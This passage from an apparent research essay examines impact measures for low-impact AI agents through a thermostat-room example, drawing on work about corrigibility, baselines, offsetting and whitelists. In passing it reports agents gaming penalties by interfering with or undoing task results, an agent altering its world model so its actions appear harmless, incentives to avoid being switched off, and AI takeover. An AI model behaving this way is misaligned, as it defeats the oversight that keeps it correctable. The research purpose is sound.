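Willig and colleagues also discuss a door with two locks. Opening one lock leaves the door shut, so comparing what happens to the door shows no effect. But the structure has changed, because whether the door opens now depends only on the remaining lock. Cutting a wire on a mild day is similar. A model with a variable for each lock would also record the change, but as a change of state, so the example supports keeping track of switches more than it supports a separate category of change.

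### Does the answer depend on the choice of variables?

Some researchers have asked that an agent's impact penalty be roughly the same however the agent represents the world, as long as its actions and their effects are the same. A penalty on state changes fails this requirement in Amodei and colleagues' fan example, because the fan changes constantly or not at all depending on what the state records. Any measure that counts structural changes also fails, because cutting the wire counts as one change in the model without W and zero in the model with it.

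The distinction between changing structure and changing state depends on which variables a model includes, but not on how it encodes them. Suppose two models describe the same system in different variables, and every state in one corresponds to exactly one state in the other. If a change to the equations of the first model alters what follows some state, the translated change alters what follows the corresponding state in the second. A structural change in one model is therefore also a structural change in the other.

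The number of mechanisms that change is less stable. Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends an earlier result that two different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well, which suggests that no set is the correct one. The thermostat room shows how this affects counting. Replace the dial's setting S with the gap D = S − T between the setting and the temperature. While the wire is intact and nobody touches the dial, the equations are:

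- next T = T + 0.5D
- next D = 0.5D

After somebody cuts the wire, they become:

- next T = T + 0.1(O − T)
- next D = D − 0.1(O − T)

The cut changes two equations in these variables, but it changed only one in the original variables because the dial kept its setting as before. A penalty for each altered mechanism would therefore double, even though the room is the same under both descriptions.

Eberhardt also asks whether the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, could help in choosing between sets of variables. In this room, both criteria favour the original set. A person can turn the dial without changing the temperature, but changing the temperature while keeping the gap fixed means warming the room and turning the dial at the same time.

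A list of variables is a bit like a frame of reference in physics. Once people have agreed how to measure and set each variable, anyone who runs the same experiment will get the same distribution of results. In this sense the facts about the wire are objective. After the cut, turning the dial no longer changes the temperature, and the models with and without W predict this equally well. They differ only in whether the cut counts as a change of state or of structure. The dependence on a frame remains, however, because somebody still has to choose the variables.

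Some choices of variables are worse than others. The forum post *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* gives the example of total cholesterol. Studies of its effect on heart disease can give contradictory results because it combines LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects. Setting total cholesterol to a given level could mean many different mixtures of the two. A variable for whether the heating works would have the same problem, since "not working" could mean that the heater is stuck off or stuck on. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* argues that variables in applied causal inference can at best be "subjective but reproducible".

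### Three tests

These arguments suggest ways to decide whether a change is structural without relying on a label. One is to count the dependencies that the changed variable gates, meaning those it can switch on or off, and another is to measure how long its new value lasts if left alone. The table applies both tests to some changes a robot might make.

| Change | Dependencies gated | How long it lasts |
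|---|---|---|
| Freezer lowers the temperature | None in this model | Almost gone after four steps |
| Robot crosses the room | Its influence on everything within reach | Until it moves again |
| Robot breaks an empty vase | Only the effect of further blows on the vase | Permanently |
| Robot moves the dial | None by the strict test | Until somebody turns it back |
| Robot trips a fuse for ten rooms | The influence of all ten dials | Until somebody resets it |
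| Robot cuts the wire | The influence of the dial and of the weather | Until somebody repairs it |

Neither test is enough by itself. Gating alone would make every step the robot takes a structural change, because its position determines what it can touch. Persistence alone would put the vase and the dial in the same category as the wire. A better candidate is a variable that both gates other dependencies and keeps its new value. The wire passes both tests, and the freezer's effect on the temperature fails both. But the tests can rank two changes differently. A fuse gates more than a wire, but somebody might reset it within a minute.

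The tests also depend on the designer's choices. Dividing the room's air into ten pockets, each with its own temperature, would multiply the number of dependencies that the wire gates. Persistence has to be judged against a time span. *Discovering Agents* assumes one by treating interventions on object-level variables as happening within a single episode, after the mechanisms have settled. If an episode lasts an afternoon, a cut wire is part of how the room works, but over thirty years of faults and repairs, W varies much as the temperature does.

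The remaining test is whether observers agree when they model the system independently. A tenant's model might include only a dial and a temperature, while an electrician's also includes wires and relays. The tenant would call cutting the wire a structural change and the electrician would call it a change of state, but both would expect the dial to stop working. An artificial agent that learned its own variables might have none that correspond to the wire or the dial, which would make even its predictions harder to compare with theirs.

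People are therefore more likely to agree on what a change does than on what kind of change it is. For a fixed list of variables, each change either alters the equations or doesn't. If the list can be revised, the distinction becomes a matter of degree, based on how much a variable gates and how long its new value lasts. The open freezer and the cut wire are far apart on this scale, and most reasonable models would put them in the same order. Moving the dial falls in between because it gates nothing by the strict test but changes the temperature the room returns to after every later disturbance.

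## Why would breaking structure matter more than moving values?

Cutting the wire is a more structural change than leaving the freezer open, but that alone doesn't make it worse. It might be worse because its effects on the thermostat room keep adding up. Suppose it is 10 degrees outside, and we add up how far the room is from 20 degrees at each step. With the open freezer, the differences are 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and their total never exceeds 10. With the cut wire, they are 0, 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on. The wire's total overtakes the freezer's with the sixth number, at about 13.1 against 9.8, and eventually grows by almost 10 at every step.

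This reason applies only to mechanisms that correct disturbances. If the robot removed the plank that knocks the dial to 25 whenever somebody opens the door, it would also make a lasting change to a mechanism, but the people in the room would be glad. A more general argument has to explain why people depend on the structure of their surroundings. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who write about AI alignment, developed such an argument in three forum posts from 2024 and 2025.

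### Plans with gaps

Their first post, *What is a Tool?*, starts with how people plan. Someone driving from San Francisco to Las Vegas might decide to take I-5 south, turn off near Bakersfield and cross the Mojave Desert, without yet knowing which exits to take, where to refuel or whether to stop at a museum. Wentworth and Lorell call these open subproblems gaps. The driver can set off with an incomplete plan because they expect to be able to fill the gaps later.

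Gaps are harmless only if the driver can fill each one without reopening the others. The choice of exit in Bakersfield hardly affects the route out of San Francisco, and most of the choices interact only through a few quantities, such as how long each stop takes. This loose coupling between subproblems saves a lot of work. If each of the five gaps has four options, a driver who can treat them separately has 20 options to consider, rather than the 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations there would be if every choice affected every other.

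An agent can destroy this property, as the robot did when it wedged open the door between two heated rooms. Before that, tenants who wanted 20 and 16 degrees could set their dials to 20 and 16. With the door open, the rooms settle at T₁ and T₂ only if the first dial is at 1.5T₁ − 0.5T₂ and the second is at 1.5T₂ − 0.5T₁, so neither tenant can work out a setting without knowing what the other wants. To get 20 and 16, they would need settings of 22 and 14, but the second dial goes no lower than 15.

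Many plans contain similar gaps, such as having to remove a screw. Wentworth and Lorell describe a tool as something that makes a whole cluster of such gaps easy to fill. A screwdriver's maker doesn't know what else its users will be doing, so the screwdriver must not interfere with the rest of any plan. One that shoots flames out of the back is no good for building a wooden house. *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?*, the second post, adds a screwdriver that switches the lights on and off, makes the nearest patch of grass grow twice as fast and posts pictures of the user's hand to Instagram. This one is less dangerous, but most builders would still prefer an ordinary screwdriver.

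The second post applies this to AI. A corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off. Wentworth and Lorell propose that a system is corrigible to the extent that people can usefully think of it as a tool. Besides having few side effects, a good tool usually lets its user see what is happening and adjust. For example, a drill that gives no warning when resistance rises will strip screws and crack wood.

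### The cake and the restaurant

The third post, *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, moves from tools to goals. A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means. The post's example is a person whose only terminal goal is to bake one chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, the person doesn't care if the oven melts, the remaining eggs break and the milk spills. But the person has no cocoa powder and has to go out to buy some before baking. Any of these accidents would be a problem during the errand, because the cake still needs the oven, eggs and milk. Getting cocoa is an instrumental goal, so it comes with unstated constraints against making the other steps harder.

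The constraints are broader in a restaurant. A chef whose terminal goal is the restaurant's long-term success bakes the same cake because a customer has ordered it. The chef doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so he or she avoids wasting ingredients or damaging tools that a future dish might need. Other chefs will also waste time searching if the eggs aren't where they expect, so the chef has reason to be predictable and to tell them about anything unusual.

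Wentworth and Lorell then suggest that an AI might be built with no terminal goal, only with care not to deprive others of widely useful resources. In a restaurant, clean plates, free counter space and money are useful for nearly everything anyone does, so a chef who took this care would rarely get in others' way, whatever they were trying to do.

The argument, together with a step that a commenter added, comes to this:

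1. People leave gaps in their plans and fill them later. Wentworth and Lorell assert this and illustrate it with the road trip, but cite no study of how people plan.
2. Leaving gaps works only if the subproblems are loosely coupled. They argue for this informally, and the counting above shows why it is plausible.
3. Anything that fills a gap well, whether a tool or an agent with an instrumental goal, must not make the other subproblems much harder. This follows from the first two premises for anyone who wants the whole plan to succeed.
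4. Instrumental goals carry roughly the same constraints whatever terminal goal they serve. The authors hope that this is true. The first post calls a related question, whether different minds leave similar gaps in their plans, "a wide-open problem".
5. Subproblems are loosely coupled because of what influences what in the environment, and agents can change this. This is the commenter's step, and it leads to the advice to protect switch variables. The open door between the rooms is an example, though an example doesn't show how common such cases are.
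6. An agent should therefore take care, above all, not to break the structure of its environment.

The premises support only a weaker conclusion, that an agent should leave alone whatever other subproblems depend on. The cake needs milk and eggs as well as a working oven, and spilling the milk changes the kitchen's state but none of its mechanisms. Nothing in the argument makes the oven more important than the milk, unless more plans depend on the oven or it is harder to replace.

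### A kitchen that needs little planning

*Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997) gives an older, more formal account of the same idea and also uses a kitchen. It examines how familiar surroundings let people act without working out how every task might affect every other. It defines a lifeworld as an environment described in terms of the customary activities that take place in it. People keep subtasks apart by doing them in different places, at different times or with different materials. They also do a good deal of upkeep that serves no particular goal, such as restocking the pantry and putting tools back. Hospital staff, for example, would keep washing their hands even if the hospital briefly had no patients.

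Agre and Horswill demonstrate this with Toast, a program that simulates a short-order cook. In one run of about 100 time steps, Toast makes an omelette, two pancakes and a slice of toast, sets the table and cleans up. It starts the toast while it waits for butter to melt. Yet it has no plan and no memory of what it has done. At each step it picks some food that is already cooking and looks up the next action for that food in a table. It performs that action unless a tool it needs is dirty, in which case it cleans the tool instead.

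The program doesn't need memory because the arrangement of the kitchen holds the information. In one version, the eggs Toast is cooking are on the counter or in a pan, and the rest are in the refrigerator. Toast faces its workspace and carries on with whatever egg it finds there.

Agre and Horswill also prove a result that bears on the second premise. If one policy cooks an egg and then stops, another makes toast and then stops, and the two use different objects, an agent can switch between them in any pattern and finish both, as long as it keeps returning to each. Because the toast policy never touches anything the egg policy uses, the egg policy goes through the same states in the same order as it would alone, with some pauses. The proof shows that complete independence is enough for handling tasks one at a time, but not that it is necessary. It also doesn't cover tasks that affect each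 other slightly, like most of those on the road trip.

Their definition of a tool is narrower than Wentworth and Lorell's. A tool must have a ready state, and the agent must always be able to return it to that state without changing anything else, as when it washes a fork. The flame-spitting screwdriver meets this definition because it is ready for the next screw as soon as it has turned the last. But any two tasks that use it in a wooden building now both affect the walls, so the tasks are no longer independent and the proof doesn't apply to them.

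Toast's kitchen also shows how much of a useful arrangement consists of ordinary values. Suppose a robot takes an egg out of the refrigerator and leaves it on the counter. The robot has changed only the egg's position, but Toast would treat the egg as one it was already cooking. The egg's position is a switch variable because it determines whether Toast acts on the egg. Yet a rule against changing switch variables would make cooking impossible, since Toast itself has to move eggs to the counter. Toast preserves the convention that every egg on the counter is one it is cooking. The convention doesn't fix any egg's position, and unlike a law of the kitchen, it holds only as long as everyone who moves eggs follows it.

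Agre and Horswill do not claim that Toast's design is very general. It suits a simulated kitchen whose rules they wrote. They also point out that people often use things in ways that aren't customary, such as prying open a lid with a spoon handle. An agent that protected only customary uses would fail to protect some of the uses people rely on.

### Whose plans, and which subproblems?

The longest objection in the comments on *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* is that the chefs in its example all work for the same restaurant. Two agents that know they share the same aims will coordinate and keep each other informed anyway, so the chefs' friendliness may come from their shared goal. The commenter predicted that an agent with no terminal goal would convert the universe into batteries, computers and robots, which are useful for almost anything, and saw no reason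 why it would respect anyone who wanted something else.

The reply was that this objection is about agents, whereas the proposal is about goals. In the proposal, each instrumental goal combines a problem to solve with constraints against interfering with other subgoals. An agent that kept to these constraints could build robots on a large scale only where this didn't obstruct the subgoals that serve many different terminal goals, and it would leave the robots available for other people's plans. This is a fair answer to the charge of misreading, and the commenter accepted it. But it relies on the fourth premise, that such widely shared constraints exist, which is the least supported of the premises.

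The same commenter then distinguished two ways to keep a subgoal from damaging the goal above it. A company that builds factories to make paperclips could check every action against that goal, but an agent without a terminal goal can't do this. The company could instead restrict itself to kinds of change that rarely do damage, such as local and reversible ones. The commenter doubted that such restrictions would work by themselves, because they tend to be "either brittle or crippling", meaning that either a clever agent gets around them or a cautious one can't do anything. The commenter preferred an agent that stops and asks a person when an action looks unusually hard to reverse.

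Another commenter suggested replacing the constraints with prices. An agent managing many robots could give each resource a virtual price, including the right to make noise or emit pollution, and let each subtask buy what it needed. The authors agreed. They had not expected absolute constraints, and hoped instead that many different goals would lead to similar ways of dividing up property rights. Prices reduce the risk of paralysis, since an agent can still do something slightly harmful if the benefit is large. However, a further comment explained that there may be no stable price when, for example, someone wants an expensive handbag only while few others have it.

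Somebody also has to decide whose plans count. One commenter described a friend playing loud dance music in the woods at night. Most of the group thought it harmless because nobody else was within hundreds of metres, but the commenter worried about the animals asleep in the trees. A reply pointed out that the constraints chefs observe do little to keep a kitchen liveable for cockroaches. The reply still saw some benefit in the idea, because a designer might need to specify an AI's goals much less precisely. Other comments argued that the constraints fail in policing and war, where the task is to obstruct somebody's plans, and that they fail once any agent is powerful enough not to need others' cooperation.

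In *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?*, Wentworth and Lorell explain that an effect counts as a side effect because it might interfere with parts of a plan outside the subproblem. Identifying side effects by looking at the environment alone therefore requires knowing which patterns in it people pick out as subproblems, a question the post raises but leaves open. This difficulty adds to the one about choosing variables. Two observers might agree on every variable and equation used to describe a building and still disagree about where one job ends and the next begins.

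The only test of the idea in these discussions was small and informal. A commenter repeatedly split some goals into subgoals, looking for units that anyone would recognize whatever their aims. The subgoals didn't fit that description, which made the commenter more pessimistic, though they conceded that a few examples weren't much evidence.

The subproblems will probably also change over time. A comment on *What is a Tool?* observed that people leave "remove this tightly fastened piece of metal" as a gap to fill later because they know screwdrivers exist, and that someone who had never heard of screwdrivers wouldn't. The post describes a similar feedback effect, in which new tools lead people to make new kinds of plans, which contain new kinds of gaps. An agent that protected today's subproblems would therefore be protecting a set that keeps changing.

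### Grave changes that break nothing

Many changes are serious even though they leave every mechanism as it was, which counts against the idea that structure matters more than values. Suppose the robot spills a cleaning fluid, and the fumes make a person in the room violently ill for a week, after which they recover completely. Their health returns to its old value, as the temperature does after the freezer has been open, and no mechanism has changed permanently. Nearly everybody would still prefer a cut wire to that week of illness.

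If the person dies, a defender of the thesis can reply that being alive is a switch variable that matters, because many dependencies hold only while the person is alive and death is permanent. This reply correctly treats the death as serious, but for the wrong reason. It would make the death of a power-station engineer a serious side effect and the death of a hermit a slight one, because the hermit influenced so little, even though killing the hermit is wrong because of the harm to the hermit.

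Spent savings are a different kind of counterexample. An agent that empties a bank account changes the balance but not the rule that deposits raise it and withdrawals lower it. Yet Wentworth and Lorell write that somebody who sets out to buy yoghurt has implicit goals, such as not spending all their savings and not dying. They describe such goals as ways of respecting modularity, by which they mean loose coupling.

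Savings belong on the list because they let a household make decisions separately. Suppose a household has $1,000 and is considering a $400 roof repair and a $300 trip. It can afford both, so it can decide on each separately. If an agent spends $500, the household can still afford either one, but not both, so whether it can take the trip depends on whether it repairs the roof. The two decisions are now tightly coupled, although no equation has changed. Agre and Horswill noticed the same thing in kitchens, where cooks mostly avoid scheduling problems by having enough pans and burners. If somebody borrows the spare burners, the cook has to schedule dishes that could previously be made independently.

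Loose coupling between plans therefore depends on spare resources as well as on mechanisms. A change of state can destroy it, and a structural change can leave it intact. If the door between the rooms is shut and the robot damages one room's heater so that it works at half strength, the two tenants can still set their dials independently. Cutting the wire takes away the ability to set the temperature with the dial, which many plans use, but even that doesn't make anybody's plans interfere with anybody else's.

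### Structural changes that people want

Reconnecting the wire is as much a structural change as cutting it. A commenter on the third post raised another example as an objection: renovating a restaurant. The head chef closes the place to add seats and replace equipment, and the other chefs can't cook or earn in the meantime. Progress towards a goal can involve temporary setbacks like this, so a chef who never made anyone else's job harder would never renovate.

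People sometimes change an environment's structure to prevent side effects. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) studies a robot that pushes a box across a room and dirties a rug on the way. The robot's model of the room leaves out the rug, so the robot can't learn to avoid it. A person alters the room instead of retraining the robot, for example by laying a protective sheet over the rug. While the sheet is in place, the box can't affect how clean the rug is.

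Their method alternates between the robot and the person, whom they call the designer. The robot computes its best route and shows the designer some sample runs. The designer estimates the penalty for side effects and picks, from a fixed list, the change to the room that has the greatest value:

value of a change = (penalty before − penalty after) − cost of the change

In one simulation, dirtying the rug carries a penalty of 5. Removing the rug carries a penalty of 0.4 per unit of area, and covering it carries a penalty of 0.2 per unit. If the rug covers ten units and the change prevents the damage entirely, removal has a net value of 5 − 4 = 1 and covering has a net value of 5 − 2 = 3, so the designer covers it. The robot then plans again in the altered room. If it can no longer do its task well enough, or the side effects haven't decreased, the designer undoes the change.

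With 24 possible changes to a 15-by-15 grid, the designer needed to see at most five sample runs to find a change that prevented the side effects without altering the robot's behaviour. This worked even when the robot couldn't avoid the side effects by taking another route, as when a rug covers the whole floor. The researchers compared it with a method in which a person disapproves of individual actions. That method made little difference unless the robot generalized from the feedback, because the robot often replaced a disapproved action with one just as bad.

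Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also surveyed people about structural changes to an environment, with 180 valid responses for each of two settings. About 74% were willing to put up a protective sheet for a household robot, and 92.5% were willing to install a pothole sensor that limits the speed of a self-driving car. Among those willing, about 64% would pay $10 for the sheet and 62% would pay $50 for the sensor. These are stated intentions, and the study assumes that the side effects aren't dangerous and that a person, not the robot, decides what to alter. The results show that structural changes can be cheap and welcome when the people affected choose them, but not that an agent could safely choose them by itself.

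A defender can answer that, by definition, none of these cases involves a side effect. If somebody asks for a repair or a protective sheet, the task requires the change, and the thesis was only about changes that the task didn't require. But an impact measure penalizes required changes too, so one that penalized structural change would penalize the electrician's repair as much as the robot's damage.

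Perhaps the direction of a structural change matters more than whether one occurred. The sheet loosens the coupling between the robot's job and the state of the rug, while the wedged door tightens the coupling between two rooms. But a rule that favours looser coupling would also favour cutting the wire, which leaves the dial with no influence on the temperature. The tenant wants their own dial, but not the neighbour's, to affect the room, and the equations don't distinguish wanted influences from unwanted ones.

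### Protecting plans that nobody has made yet

The restaurant example supports a more modest version of the claim, which is easier to defend. The chef is careful with tools because tomorrow's orders are unknown. An agent usually doesn't know what the people around it will want later either, so it should be extra careful about changing mechanisms.

Suppose the room and the weather are both at 20 degrees, and each day there is a 10% chance that somebody wants a different temperature. If the robot has moved the dial, the first person to notice can undo the damage by turning it back. If the robot has cut the wire, about ten people will turn a dial that does nothing over the next 100 days, unless somebody repairs the wire. On the day of the cut, none of these people had a plan that the robot could have looked up and avoided disrupting, but it could have known that people use heating controls for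 purposes it can't foresee.

How much extra caution a mechanism deserves depends on how many plans are likely to use it before somebody restores it, and on how hard it is to repair. Unplugging a wire that can be plugged back in within seconds matters hardly more than turning the dial. The same two considerations apply to some values. An empty savings account obstructs many unforeseen plans and takes years to refill, so by this reasoning emptying one deserves more caution than cutting most wires. Harm to a person is bad regardless of how many plans it obstructs, so an agent needs a separate reason to avoid it.

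## What do measures that compare states miss?

The simplest impact measure counts the variables an agent affects. It fails because every act affects nearly everything slightly. A robot that crosses the thermostat room stirs the air, gives off heat and exerts a tiny gravitational pull on every object in the building. If a model has N variables, every act changes all of them, and the penalty is λ per variable, then every act receives the same penalty, λN. Subtracting λN from the score of every act doesn't change which act scores best. Only doing nothing has a smaller penalty, so the agent will either do nothing or do exactly what it would have done without a penalty.

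This failure might not appear until late. A robot with a crude model of the room may believe that it affects only the boxes it carries, so the count works and the robot passes its safety tests. If it later learns enough physics to realize that it disturbs all the air in the building, the penalty stops having any effect, although nobody has changed the measure. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) warn that as an agent's model of the world improves, its estimate of its impact may drift away from what people mean by "impact". An agent might also alter its model so that its actions appear harmless. They knew of hardly any research on either problem.

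### How far apart are two states?

A better measure takes account of the size of each change. The designer describes a state by a list of numbers, called features, and compares them with the same features in the baseline. Naiff and Goel give this version, which uses the largest gap:

d(s, b) = E[maxᵢ |φᵢ(s) − φᵢ(b)|]

Here φᵢ is the i-th feature, and E averages over whatever is uncertain about the two states. The penalty for the robot's body heat might now be a thousandth of a degree, while the penalty for the open freezer is 5 degrees.

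If a measure counts only the largest gap, an agent that has moved one feature by 5 can move all the others by up to 5 without increasing the measured impact. Adding up the gaps avoids this, but somebody still has to decide how many degrees are as bad as one broken vase. The physical size of a change doesn't show how bad it is. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's example of an AI that calculates that its actions have unbalanced the Earth very slightly, so that the planets' orbits will be noticeably different in a billion years. If impact means the amount of mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial by comparison.

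We can avoid this problem in the thermostat room by comparing only temperatures, so that d is the number of degrees between the actual room and the baseline.

### What each baseline encourages

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that the literature on side effects uses the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a standard for judging the agent's performance. But a badly chosen baseline can still give the agent a reason to do harm.

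The most obvious baseline is the starting state, which Amodei and colleagues rejected because the agent would also resist changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference and tested for it in a small simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer, and the agent is rewarded for reaching a certain square, which it can do equally quickly with or without knocking the dish off the belt. Agents with no penalty mostly left the sushi alone and scored 0.8, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. Agents penalised for losing options compared with the starting state knocked the sushi off the belt and scored 0. One other penalty avoided this only because, like the count of affected variables, it was at its maximum whatever the agent did.

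A penalty on changes of state could even lead the robot to interfere by cutting the wire, which is a structural change. Suppose it is 20 degrees outside and a tenant turns the dial from 20 to 25. With the wire intact, the room warms towards 25, and the robot's penalties for the first three steps are 2.5, 3.75 and about 4.4. If the robot cuts the wire first, the room stays at 20 and the penalty is zero.

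The inaction baseline is the state the environment would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. In the sushi restaurant, the customer eats the dish in this baseline too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline encourages offsetting, which means undoing the results of the task. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a vase on a conveyor belt that would break at the end of the belt. The agent received a reward of 50 for taking the vase off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. With several of the penalties, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back on. Lindner and colleagues explain that designers usually reward completing a task but not its consequences, even though these are often the reason for the task.

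Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend the stepwise inaction baseline, which they credit to Turner and colleagues. At each step, this baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The agent receives a penalty for taking the vase off the belt once, when it earns the reward. Putting the vase back later wouldn't undo that penalty, and in the experiment no agent with this baseline put it back.

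### Delayed effects

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed damage. Suppose an agent puts a vase on the belt, and it breaks two steps later. Right after the action, the vase is still whole, so there is no damage to penalize. By the time it breaks, the baseline starts from a state in which the vase is already on the belt, so the vase breaks in the baseline too and the agent is never penalized.

To fix this, Krakovna and colleagues use inaction rollouts, which are simulated futures in which the agent does nothing more. One rollout starts from the actual state and the other from the baseline, and the measure compares them step by step. In the second rollout the vase never goes on the belt, so the damage shows up. With a distance between states, their weighting becomes:

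penalty for one action = (1 − γ) × [d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + …]

Here dₖ is the distance between the rollouts after k steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later differences.

The table gives the distances in degrees for the thermostat room, which starts at 20 with the dial at 20.

| Baseline | Freezer left open | Wire cut, 0 degrees outside | Wire cut, 20 degrees outside |
|---|---|---|---|
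| Starting state | 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 0, 2, 3.8, 5.42 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Inaction | 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 0, 2, 3.8, 5.42 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Stepwise, no rollouts | 5, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Stepwise, with rollouts | 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 0, 2, 3.8, 5.42 | 0, 0, 0 |

Without rollouts, cutting the wire goes unpenalized under the stepwise baseline, even in freezing weather. The cut adds no immediate penalty, and from the next step on, the baseline room has a cut wire too. With rollouts, the robot is penalized for the whole sequence when it acts, but which action gets the larger penalty depends on γ. When γ is 0.5, the penalty is about 3.3 for leaving the freezer open and about 1.8 for cutting the wire. When γ is 0.9, the penalties are about 0.9 and about 9.5. Cutting the wire has the smaller penalty when γ is below about 0.62, so a designer who cares mostly about the near future will teach the robot to cut the wire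 rather than leave the freezer open.

Naiff and Goel also describe a 2022 proposal by Griffin and colleagues that penalizes the agent for increases in distance and rewards it equally for decreases. The penalties and rewards cancel, so only the distance at the end of the task matters. If the task ends one step after the robot's mistake, the open freezer leaves the room 2.5 degrees from the baseline and the cut wire leaves it 2 degrees away. If it ends after four steps, the distances are about 0.3 and 6.9 degrees. Counting only the final distance is reasonable if the agent's responsibility ends with the task, but it leaves out how much the room with the cut wire cools afterward.

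### When undoing a change is the right thing to do

Some offsetting is desirable. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind may knock over a vase, so the agent ought to close it. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not cancel that penalty.

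The result is worse when the distance is measured in degrees. Suppose it is 0 degrees outside, and the robot unplugs the wire to get past. One step later, the room is at 18. If the robot plugs the wire back in, the next two temperatures are 19 and 19.5. If it does nothing, they are 16.2 and 14.58. The two futures differ by 0, 2.8 and 4.92 degrees, compared with 0, 2 and 3.8 when the robot unplugged the wire, so the repair gets a larger penalty than the damage did. The inaction baseline would give the right result here, since plugging the wire back in brings the room closer to the temperature it would have had if the robot had never acted.

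Lindner and colleagues suggest that offsetting is desirable when it undoes something the agent did on the way to its goal, such as opening a door, and undesirable when it undoes a consequence of reaching the goal. A designer with a causal graph of the environment can identify these consequences as the variables that the goal state influences, and could then leave the agent free to restore everything else. This also requires a definite goal state, which many tasks lack.

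Another proposal is to allow all offsetting but keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task's result lasts. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh real side effects, and that it gives the agent a reason to avoid being switched off. Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent plans a few steps at a time and compares each plan with doing nothing for the same period. The agent would then close the door behind it but have no reason to reverse something it did years ago, which people may since have relied on in making decisions.

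Doing nothing may also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash and spill any coffee inside, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling the coffee itself. A baseline such as "follow the road" would solve this, but it works only for driving. Assuming inaction also causes problems in rollouts. An agent that jumps can't plan its landing if the simulation assumes that it does nothing after take-off. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead. A robot that unplugs a wire and intends to plug it back in would then be penalized only for the short time the wire is unplugged.

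### Why no inaction baseline detects the cut on a mild day

The last column of the table contains only zeros, and changing the baseline can't fix this. With everything at 20 degrees, the room stays at 20 whether or not the wire is cut. It is therefore at 20 in the starting state, in the inaction and stepwise baselines, and at every step of every rollout. The distance between 20 and 20 is zero under any distance measure, so a longer rollout or a larger λ doesn't change the result either.

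The designer could add the wire to the list of features, with a value of 1 while it is intact and 0 once somebody cuts it. The measure would then detect the cut immediately, but it would assign the same penalty for cutting a wire that controls ten rooms, a wire that controls one, and an old wire that no longer leads anywhere. To weight the wires properly, the designer would have to know what each one does, which is information about mechanisms, not state. The designer would also have to think of each wire in advance, which an impact measure was meant to make unnecessary.

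Simulating a tenant turning the dial would also reveal the cut. But on most days nobody touches the dial, so a simulation of the most likely future wouldn't include anyone turning it. Some recent work, including *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, builds on measures of what an agent could still achieve instead of comparing states.

### A list of permitted changes

A whitelist replaces distance with a list of changes the agent may make. The designer shows the agent examples of allowed changes, such as a box going from closed to open, and the agent is penalized for every change that isn't on the list. In one version, the agent assigns probabilities to what kind of thing each object is. If its action makes it 90% sure that a vase has become a pile of shards, the penalty is proportional to the probability that shifted from vase to shards. Because a whitelist specifies the direction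 of each change, it can permit mending a vase without permitting breaking one, whereas a distance treats both changes alike.

A whitelist detects a structural change only if the change alters the type of some object. It would catch the cut wire on a mild day if "wire" and "cut wire" were different types. It would miss the heater that works at half strength and a hard drive wiped with a magnet, because both objects keep their type.

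The main objection to a whitelist of permitted changes is that it needs causal knowledge about each workplace. Moving a vase from beside a conveyor belt onto the belt looks harmless, so the designer might well permit it, but the vase breaks when it reaches the end. If the designer forbids the move, the agent can't work in a vase factory, where the belt carries each vase to the next stage of production. Both moves change the object in the same way, so only someone who knows where the belt leads can tell them apart. A whitelist that applies to every change, not only the agent's own, also encourages interference, because the agent will try to stop people from making changes that aren't on the list.

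### Chaos, and comparing probabilities

In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny differences grow into large ones. If we simulate next month once with the robot crossing the room and once with it standing still, storms may fall on different days in the two simulations. Lindner and colleagues point out that a comparison between two particular futures then penalizes every action heavily. The agent will do nothing unless the designer lowers λ, perhaps so far that the penalty no longer prevents real harm. Better predictions make this worse because the agent can trace more of the consequences of moving. Describing the world more coarsely helps only in part, since even a coarse description would show a storm.

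The thermostat instead shrinks the differences. The distance between two futures therefore depends on how careful the agent was and on whether the environment enlarges or corrects disturbances.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare probabilities instead of particular futures. Their example is an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. Because the voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, one candidate wins instead of the other. They argue that this shouldn't count as a high impact, because many small events could have swung such an election. They count the changes that somebody could have predicted beforehand from knowing that the AI was on.

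To define this, they imagine that a signal has to pass through an unstable gas to turn the AI on. Call the event that it gets through X. There is a tiny chance that it doesn't, so it makes sense to ask how probable various futures are without the AI. The designer then chooses a huge number of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. Two futures count as the same if all these measurements agree. The penalty is the largest difference that the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values V:

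R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | not X)|

The individual measurements needn't be important. The idea is that an AI can't take over the world without disturbing many of them, and that using millions or billions of them makes loopholes hard to find. The measurements must exclude anything tied directly to X, such as the AI's own electricity use.

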